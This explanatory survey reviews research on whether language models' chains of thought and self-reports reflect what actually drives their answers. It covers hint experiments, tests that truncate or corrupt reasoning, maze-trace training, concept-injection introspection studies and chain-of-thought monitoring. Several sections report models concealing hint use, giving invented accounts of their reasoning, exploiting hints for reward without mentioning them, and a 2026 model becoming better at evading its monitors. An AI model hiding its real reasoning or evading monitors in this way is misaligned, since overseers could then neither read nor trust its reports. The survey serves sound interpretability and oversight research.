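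Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that their hints included answers suggested by a supposed expert and patterns in the position of the right answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for those answers in their written reasoning.

Models trained specifically to reason are more likely to describe what influenced their answers. Their training usually rewards right answers to hard problems without grading the reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the same company's ordinary model.

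Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. According to Young, the reasoning that left the hint out was longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

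Young then adapted the experiment for 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and hints given in words switched the answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint and depended on it in 69.7% of those cases. The table gives some of the results beside the earlier ones.

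| Model | Experiment | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

Experiments have reported three very different acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1, so comparisons between models tested in different experiments are unreliable. Young suggests that his figure is higher than Chen's because his hints were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, or because the company hosting the model had updated it. Even in Young's experiment, which tested every model under the same conditions, the rates ranged from about 40% to 90%, and model size explained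 very little of the difference.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the type of hint. When Young told a model that it had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, its reasoning acknowledged this in only 35.5% of the switched cases. The rate was 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

Written reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint influenced the answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a method that relied mainly on keywords counted 97.3% of the reasoning as faithful, while the stricter judge counted 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of other considerations.

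Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and usually justify the answer rather than recount how the model reached it.

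Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, with a hint only the second time, and 250 answers switch to the hinted option. If 60 answers would have changed the second time even without a hint, 20 of them to the hinted option, then the hint didn't cause those 20 switches, and omitting it from the reasoning was correct. Young reduced this problem by having the models always choose the most probable token, but he ran each question only once without a hint.

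However, accidents can't explain all the low rates. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found systematic biases that the reasoning never mentioned, even on naturally worded questions with nothing planted in them. It also found models using plainly illogical shortcuts to reach an answer.

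### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to understand how a model works. In a sample of 42 medical papers, 16 did so. The hint experiments are a good reason to check a chain of thought before treating it this way, but they can easily make the reasoning seem less relevant to the answer than it is.

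Suppose a model has to choose between four diagnoses, and a hint points to pneumonia. Its written reasoning goes through the symptoms, gives more weight to the cough than to the rash, and ends with pneumonia, without mentioning the hint. Perhaps the hint fixed the answer directly, and the reasoning made no difference. Or perhaps the hint made the model more likely to write that the cough was important, and this sentence then led to the answer. In that case the reasoning did help to fix the answer, but it left out why the model gave the cough more weight. Maier's professor may have been in a similar position, with the moving cord making him think of monkeys and that image then leading him to the solution.

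*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues for the second possibility, that hidden information can nudge the choices a model makes as it reasons while the text stays plausible. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes Turpin's experiment as a test of the simplest causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Turpin's hints changed the answers without being mentioned in the reasoning, but the reasoning also changed to argue for a different answer. The hints could have had their whole effect through those arguments, so the result may not rule out the simplest picture, despite the usual reading.

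*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise holds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Whether such reasoning is faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. It may show which symptoms led to the diagnosis, but it won't show whether the model would have given the same diagnosis without the hint. To find out whether the symptoms mattered at all, a researcher has to change the reasoning.

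### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and had the model answer from what was left each time.

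The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. One question said that 30% of an imaginary people called Huhulians own at least one television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it continued from the new number and got 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was still on the list, so the written number had clearly helped determine the answer.

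Lanham and colleagues scored how much each kind of change affected the answer. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever they made the cut or put the mistake, and 1 means it always changed. The table shows four of the eight sets.

| Questions | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
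| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. For logic, the reasoning often changed the answer but almost never improved the overall score, so researchers who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the reasoning had no effect.

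An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that can reach the same answer without its reasoning may still have used the reasoning when it was there. The planted mistakes are a better test, because a mistake should lead the model to a wrong answer if it is using the reasoning. But the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after the mistake, and it could have corrected the mistake there. Up to a fifth of the planted sentences may also not have been plausible mistakes.

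Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length, to test whether the model only needed more forward passes before answering. The dots didn't improve accuracy. They then had another model reword the reasoning, to test whether the original phrasing contained a hidden code that helped the model, and accuracy stayed about the same. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to have helped this model.

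How much the reasoning mattered also depended on how hard the task was for the model. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. On addition problems, larger models depended less on their reasoning, and all the models depended less on it when the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether the result about size, which came from a single company's models, held for others. As the title suggests, a model may score badly on this kind of test because it is good at the task and doesn't need to write anything down. Similarly, in Downey's handwriting study, the writer's images began to guide the hand only when writing became difficult.

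### Reasoning borrowed from the wrong maze

A group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University asked whether a model's written reasoning has to be about the problem at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They chose mazes because a standard search method, A\*, solves them in steps that a computer can check.

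A\* gives each square a score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the square and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go, and it always explores the square with the lowest score next. The researchers recorded every step of these searches, and this record, or trace, served as the chain of thought. They trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct traces and paths. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but with each trace moved to a different maze. They trained a third group on paths without traces.

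On new mazes of the same kind, the models trained only on paths solved 10.0%, those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with wrong traces solved 83.3%. On another type of maze, full of loops and open spaces, the models trained with wrong traces solved 89.1%, while those trained with correct traces solved 56.2%. The models trained with wrong traces never wrote a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were given.

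Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. In one case, further training that rewarded correct paths raised the share of looped mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of those solutions with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. The length of a trace was also only weakly related to the difficulty of the maze, so a long chain of thought isn't a reliable sign that a model is working harder.

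A difference in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Lanham and colleagues, whose model got no benefit from meaningless dots. That model had not been trained to use dots, whereas the maze models were trained on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant traces. The consistency of the training traces also seems to matter. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger proportion of the traces, the models' performance first fell and then recovered.

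The experiment changed the traces that models learned from, but it did not change a trace while a trained model was using it, so the comparison between the groups is compatible with two explanations. Training on traces may have taught the models about grids and neighbouring squares, and they may then have solved the mazes without relying on the traces they wrote. Or the traces may have carried useful information in a form that has nothing to do with A\*. In either case, it would be wrong to read such a trace as a record of how the model found the path. The models were also tiny and wrote in a vocabulary of 944 tokens, although the researchers found largely similar results when they further trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on ordinary language.

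### The comparison with mental images

One maze model writes a correct search before it gives the path, and another writes a search of a different maze, yet both give the right path, much as two people can write "Peter" after different mental images. As with the images, one kind of written search may still affect the answer of a model that writes it, even if other models can find the path without it.

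A chain of thought, unlike a mental image, is a public record, so readers can check what it contained and whether it came before the answer without relying on a report.

The chain of thought also combines two roles that are separate in a person. The inner sound of "Peter" might help cause the writing, and the report "I heard it" describes that sound afterwards. When a model writes "120 + 25 = 145", the same line is both the possible cause and what we read as a report. It is more like a person's working on paper, or thinking aloud during mental arithmetic, than a memory of an image. This makes the claim easier to test, and the Huhulian example shows how well a test can work.

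It also means that we can learn rather little about mental images from experiments on models. People don't learn to move by training on half a million of someone else's images, and nothing in a person corresponds to feeding the inner sound back in as written text.

### When the model needs to write things down

The most encouraging results come from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, noticed that the usual hints, like "the answer is A", are so simple that a model can use them in one forward pass without writing about them. It therefore made hints that were harder to use, such as one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

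METR also fixed some flaws in the earlier experiments. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so the models couldn't succeed by guessing among four options. It kept only problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so if that model then gave the right answer with a hint available, it had almost certainly used the hint.

To find out which hints needed written reasoning, METR measured how much probability a model gave to the hint's answer when it had to reply immediately. If the figure was 1% or less, METR counted written reasoning as necessary. In 21,272 runs with hints of this kind, it found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. Those three may have been labelling errors.

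The standard for a pass was fairly relaxed, though. Suppose the hint gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This reasoning would pass because it shows the calculation, although it lies about where the numbers came from. When METR required the reasoning to mention the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints. The models had also mostly ignored the hints at first, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them pay attention. The result is still impressive, and it fits what Lanham and colleagues found with algebra and easy science questions. When a task is too hard to do in one pass, the steps tend to appear in the text, even if the model misstates where they came from.

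Dhoot replicated work by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families and found much the same pattern. Models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When a hint required some computation, they followed it without mentioning it about as often as expected by chance.

METR also had a language model look for signs that another model had used a hint. This detector saw the problem and the reasoning but not the hint. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It was almost as good when the hint was so simple that the model didn't need to mention it in its reasoning, perhaps because an answer that appears without any proper solution looks suspicious. Some of the detector's success may have come from the choice of problems, since the runs with hints used problems the model couldn't solve and the others used problems it sometimes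 could.

Even these rates could produce many false alarms. If 100 runs in 100,000 involved something hidden, such a detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. The detector could still be useful to a company that can check 3,900 runs but not 100,000.

### Reading reasoning to monitor models

Companies want to read chains of thought mainly to notice when a model is about to do something harmful. Reasoning that regularly precedes harmful acts can warn of them even if it doesn't cause them or fully explain them.

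Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defended monitoring on this basis and called it a new but fragile opportunity. The paper's many authors included researchers from rival developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalled that researchers once expected AI agents to reason entirely in long lists of numbers that nobody could read. He argued that the transformer, the design of most current language models, instead forces them to reason in readable language. A forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a long calculation has to pass through the text.

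Kambhampati's group is less convinced. In *Position* (2025), it argues against treating the tokens in a chain of thought as thoughts. It finds it ironic that researchers are pleading with companies to keep chains of thought readable just as people are realising that the text may not mean what it appears to mean. It also points out that some commercial models show users only a summary. The maze experiments support the group's warning, because training that rewards only correct answers doesn't specifically encourage readable steps. But they don't show that the reasoning of large models is usually irrelevant, and METR's results suggest that it is often relevant when the task is hard.

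Korbak and colleagues also worried about training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) agrees that current models are typically monitorable when they need to reason in writing to reach an answer, but says there is no guarantee this will last. It proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning covers everything needed to reach the answer. It advises developers not to train models on these measures, because a model could learn to produce reasoning that scores well without being more informative.

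OpenAI's newest results suggest that the worry was justified. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. According to Gizmodo, a longer safety document called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

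These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it normally does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still uses chains of thought for monitoring, but it said the results showed the need for other ways of auditing a model.

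Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also uses a looped transformer, a design that repeats some of the same calculations before it produces a token. The experts it quoted feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the steps, though they didn't necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. METR's best results concern problems that a model can't solve without writing, and there will be fewer of these if future models can do more of their work before each token.

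## Whether a language model can report its own internal states

A chain of thought can't show the work a model does before it writes anything. To learn about that work, someone might ask the model how it reached its answer. The reply is the nearest thing a model has to an introspective report. Researchers with access to the model can check the reply more directly than anyone can check a person's report, because they can read and change the numbers the model computes with.

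### A sum and the model's account of it

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that it had used a different method.

The model used two paths at the same time, and neither carried a 1. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other computed the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

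The researchers could not easily trace the paths in the original model, because its state at any moment consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single unit often has several unrelated functions. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million simpler units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. To find out what the features did when the model added numbers, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature. They then mapped how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and dropped the weak links.

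This map describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing activity in the original. For example, the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones.

They did the same with addition, and a companion paper by the same group gives the results for 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. This pattern doesn't always hold, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

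The addition features were also active when the model processed a list of academic references. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with the "9 plus 9" features, it predicted 1998, so the last-digit path does help produce the answers. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

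The model's explanation was partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But any schoolbook account of the sum would mention 6 and 9, and the model's training data contain many such accounts. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating those accounts, and learned to do sums by a separate process. Someone who had never looked inside the model could have written the same explanation, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess the participants' reasons without seeing the job application.

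This is one explanation of one sum, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves. The question "how did you get that?" may also prompt a description of the textbook method.

### What a correct report would have to show

Even if the model had described the two paths correctly, it might have been repeating something about language models from its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a description to be accurate and also to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but it may say this only because its developers trained it to.

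Lindsey adds that the state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model has mentioned bread in five sentences in a row, any reader of the text, including the model, can infer that something is making it write about bread.

Lindsey's last condition is that the model must register the state before describing it. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the steering made that the most likely next word, without first registering the state. Lindsey admits he has no direct evidence that any model meets this condition, though he designed his main experiment to make this simpler explanation less likely.

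### Inserting a concept

The experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. This leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that represents dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers can insert thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
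4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add *v* to the model's activations *h* at one layer, so that they become *h* + *sv*, where *s* sets the strength.

Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and nine Claude models, all from 2025 or earlier. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and the model both reported an inserted thought and identified it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, so that it couldn't have discovered the concept by reading its own reply.

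The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when the thought was inserted at the most effective strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly available models claimed to detect a thought. A model's true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, so a 20% success rate is far above chance.

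The failures were often strange. With "ocean" inserted, the model once wrote that there was no inserted thought and then that the ocean remained calm. In another case, it wrote that it detected nothing, put "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then wrote that something was odd. When the insertion was too strong, the model could stop addressing the question. With "dust" inserted, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

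To test whether inserting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey inserted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. It did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it mention the inserted concept, such as dust. In this version, the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

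These results show a causal link from state to report. When Lindsey changed the state, the report changed to match what he had inserted.

The experiment links only part of what the models wrote to the inserted patterns. In one successful trial, Lindsey inserted a pattern for the word "constellations", and Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. This reads like a report of mental imagery, but Lindsey had inserted only a pattern for the word. The experiment supports the claim that something was there and that it concerned constellations. The model may have confabulated the vividness, and Lindsey doesn't claim that it experienced anything.

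The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reports about voluntary acts. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

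Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 was then more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Inserting a different concept did not have this effect. Inserting bread after the forced reply didn't either, so the model's answer seems to depend on its state before the word appeared.

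Wegner and Wheatley's students made a similar mistake about stopping the cursor on the swan. In both experiments, a matching thought came before an act that somebody else produced.

The model's claim depended on its internal state, so it was more than a guess. But that state had not produced the word, because Lindsey had typed it. A report can therefore depend on an earlier state and still be wrong about what that state did. The model may have been right in a weaker sense, if the insertion had inclined it to say "bread". The inner sound of a word might likewise have inclined James to write it without moving his hand.

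Lindsey also found that an internal state can be present without affecting the output. He asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations resembled the pattern for aquariums, and did so more closely than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums. In the older models the pattern lasted until the final layer, and Lindsey compares this to a motor impulse. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the words the model wrote.

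The pattern in the older models resembles the idea of a movement in James's theory, while the one in Opus 4.1 is more like Woodworth's by-play, at least during this task.

### The same experiment in other models

Later researchers have confirmed that models can detect inserted concepts, but have also found reasons to doubt how much the models know about them. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms with a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in later training. Lindsey had likewise found that models without that training did no better than chance. He also co-authored the Macar study, so it isn't a fully independent check.

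Other researchers repeated the experiment with large open-source models. These models could often detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. One of Lindsey's less restricted models also tended to name apples, along with elephants, when it falsely reported an inserted thought.

The causal link may therefore be weaker than the successful examples suggest. The model may have a general mechanism for detecting activity that doesn't fit the context, and then have to infer what triggered it. A person in this position might correctly say "something made me do that" and then name the wrong cause. Lindsey suggested such a mechanism, but pointed out that models detect some concepts better than others, so it can't respond equally to all unusual activity.

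How researchers phrase the prompt also greatly affects how often a model detects insertions. In another replication, a model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2% when the researchers gave it accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts they had inserted carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.62. Perfect identification would carry about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model was still far from naming them reliably.

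Training can also help a model report its internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that learned to detect and name briefly inserted concepts. It could do this even for concepts that had not appeared in its training, so it probably had not just memorised a list of answers. But it may have learned to recognise the effects of insertion, which would not help it explain how it adds 36 and 59.

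### Preferences chosen by the researchers

Inserted concepts are artificial and very simple. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to an ordinary choice. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For Macbeth, for instance, the models always chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height.

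The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. They added up the weighted features of each flat to work out which one he would choose, as in the earlier example about renting. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights that best explained them. These closely matched the assigned weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

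Researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices.

| What the researchers compared with the weights calculated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, before they learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
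| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on how to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the calculated weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

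Common sense can't explain the result, because the weights were random. The original models had plenty of common sense about flats, but their reports were almost no help in predicting the new weights. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the arithmetic case, where the model could have given its answer without knowing anything about itself.

But the experiment shows that training changed the models' reports, not that the models made those reports by consulting the preferences that guided their choices. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately produced a tendency to choose low ceilings and a tendency to say that low ceilings matter. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. The same difficulty arises with the imaginary writer, whose decision produced both an inner sound and a movement of the hand.

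Researchers could test this by altering the preference inside a trained model, without further training, and checking whether its reports changed along with its choices. Lindsey cites a partial test by Wang and colleagues, who made a model favour risky options by adding a single learned pattern to its activations. The model's descriptions of itself also reflected this tendency, but the pattern could have influenced the choices and the descriptions separately.

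Plunkett and colleagues also asked about preferences they had not trained into the models, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would choose. Training on how to report weights raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. They took this as a sign that the training had improved the models' general ability to explain their decisions. That may be right, but common sense could account for more of the accuracy here than it could for the trained preferences. If a model chooses cereals for Valjean based on what people generally like, a guess about what people generally like will also describe its choices fairly well.

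### Predicting one's own answers

An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model knows more about itself than another model can learn from outside. The researchers asked models what they would do in imaginary situations. One question asked for the second letter of the model's response if someone asked it to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

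The researchers trained both Meta's Llama 70B and GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behaviour. They then did the same with examples of GPT-4o's behaviour. In tests on new kinds of task, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% correct | 36.6% correct |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% correct | 49.4% correct |

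GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain why it did worse at predicting Llama. Giving it more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap either.

Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. They did not train it on any new questions about itself, yet its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So the predictions weren't based only on what the model had learned about its old behaviour.

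They suggested that a model does this by simulating itself. It begins to work out its answer as if someone had asked the question, then reads off the second letter. A person could do much the same if asked what they would say in response to "salt", by trying it and getting "pepper". Simulation would explain why the models failed when the imaginary answer was long, such as a film review, since that is too much to work out in one go.

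If this is how it works, the prediction depends on the process that produces the answer, which Plunkett's experiment can't show. But the prediction would reveal only what the model would say, not how it produces the answer. A person who thinks of "pepper" doesn't learn from this why the word came to mind, and the model could predict that it will answer 95 for 36 + 59 while still wrongly reporting that it carries the 1.

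In the test most relevant to explaining an act, researchers asked whether models could predict when a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama predicted its own reaction to "Are you sure?" correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, given the same examples, predicted Llama's reaction correctly 76.5% of the time. We therefore can't treat Llama's predictions as more than good guesses about a model's habits.

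### The dispute over privileged access

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds if they can learn about them in a way nobody else can. Binder and colleagues took their results as evidence that models have something similar. Song and colleagues disagreed in 2025. According to Lindsey, they found that models are generally better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that a model predicts itself no better than this resemblance would lead us to expect.

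Suppose that Llama has a near twin, with almost the same design and training. Llama predicts itself correctly 48% of the time, GPT-4o predicts it 32% of the time, and the twin predicts it 47% of the time. Llama's lead over GPT-4o would then be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the twin does almost as well without access to Llama's states. Binder's comparison of two quite different models can't rule out this possibility.

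Lindsey's interpretation lies between the two. He thinks models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of what is going on inside them. He prefers to call it self-modelling, and to keep "introspection" for access to a model's present states.

Researchers disagree partly about what "introspection" should mean. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Song and colleagues objected that this definition is too broad, because a model could infer something true about itself from its own earlier replies and count as introspecting, although any other reader could make the same inference. They proposed that introspection has to be more reliable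 than any method that requires no more computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. Lindsey finds their definition more convincing.

Song and colleagues are right that a model has no special authority if anyone could have given its report. But Comsa and Shanahan's definition is more useful for finding out what determined an answer. Suppose a model reads its own reasoning and correctly reports that it chose pneumonia because it had written that the cough was important. That explanation is true even though an outsider could also have given it. Privileged access matters when there is no other evidence, as when a person reports having had an image a fraction of a second before moving a finger.

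Neither definition requires the reported state to have caused the act. Lindsey had chosen the word "bread", but when the model claimed to have meant it, the model was still reporting something about its earlier state that no outsider could have learned from the conversation.

### States a model can put into words

If a model can sometimes report an inserted concept but can't report how it adds, the states it can describe may differ from those it can't. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued for such a distinction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscientific theory that a small part of the brain's processing becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most of it stays automatic and inaccessible.

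Gurnee and colleagues devised a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in a language model. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect, across many contexts, of an internal activation on what the model eventually writes. If strengthening a pattern generally makes the model more likely to write "rabbit" later, the model is ready to put that pattern into words as "rabbit". They call the set of such patterns the J-space.

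Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to the brain activity that people can describe and control, such as an image that pops into someone's head. If the comparison holds, it could explain why models describe some of their states correctly and invent accounts of others. The two addition paths may lie outside the J-space, in which case the model would have had only the schoolbook method to base its account on.

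In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) write that the J-space lies within a band of the model's middle layers. They discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it is not an independent replication.

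The lens measures a causal effect of internal states on words, though to some extent this is built into the method, which picks out patterns by their effect on what the model writes. The measured effect is an average over many contexts, so a pattern can belong to the J-space and have no effect on a particular occasion. And making a model likely to write "rabbit" is different from making it correctly report that it had a rabbit in mind.

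Lindsey and colleagues had already given Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write the next line. Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features or replaced them with others, the probability of the last word changed.

This is much like James hearing a word before he wrote it, except that researchers could remove the model's word and see what happened to the writing. The intervention shows that the anticipated word helped determine the rhyme, and this result doesn't depend on whether the model could report having planned it. To also test such a report, researchers would need to suppress "rabbit", ask the model which word it had planned, and see whether the rhyme and the report changed together.
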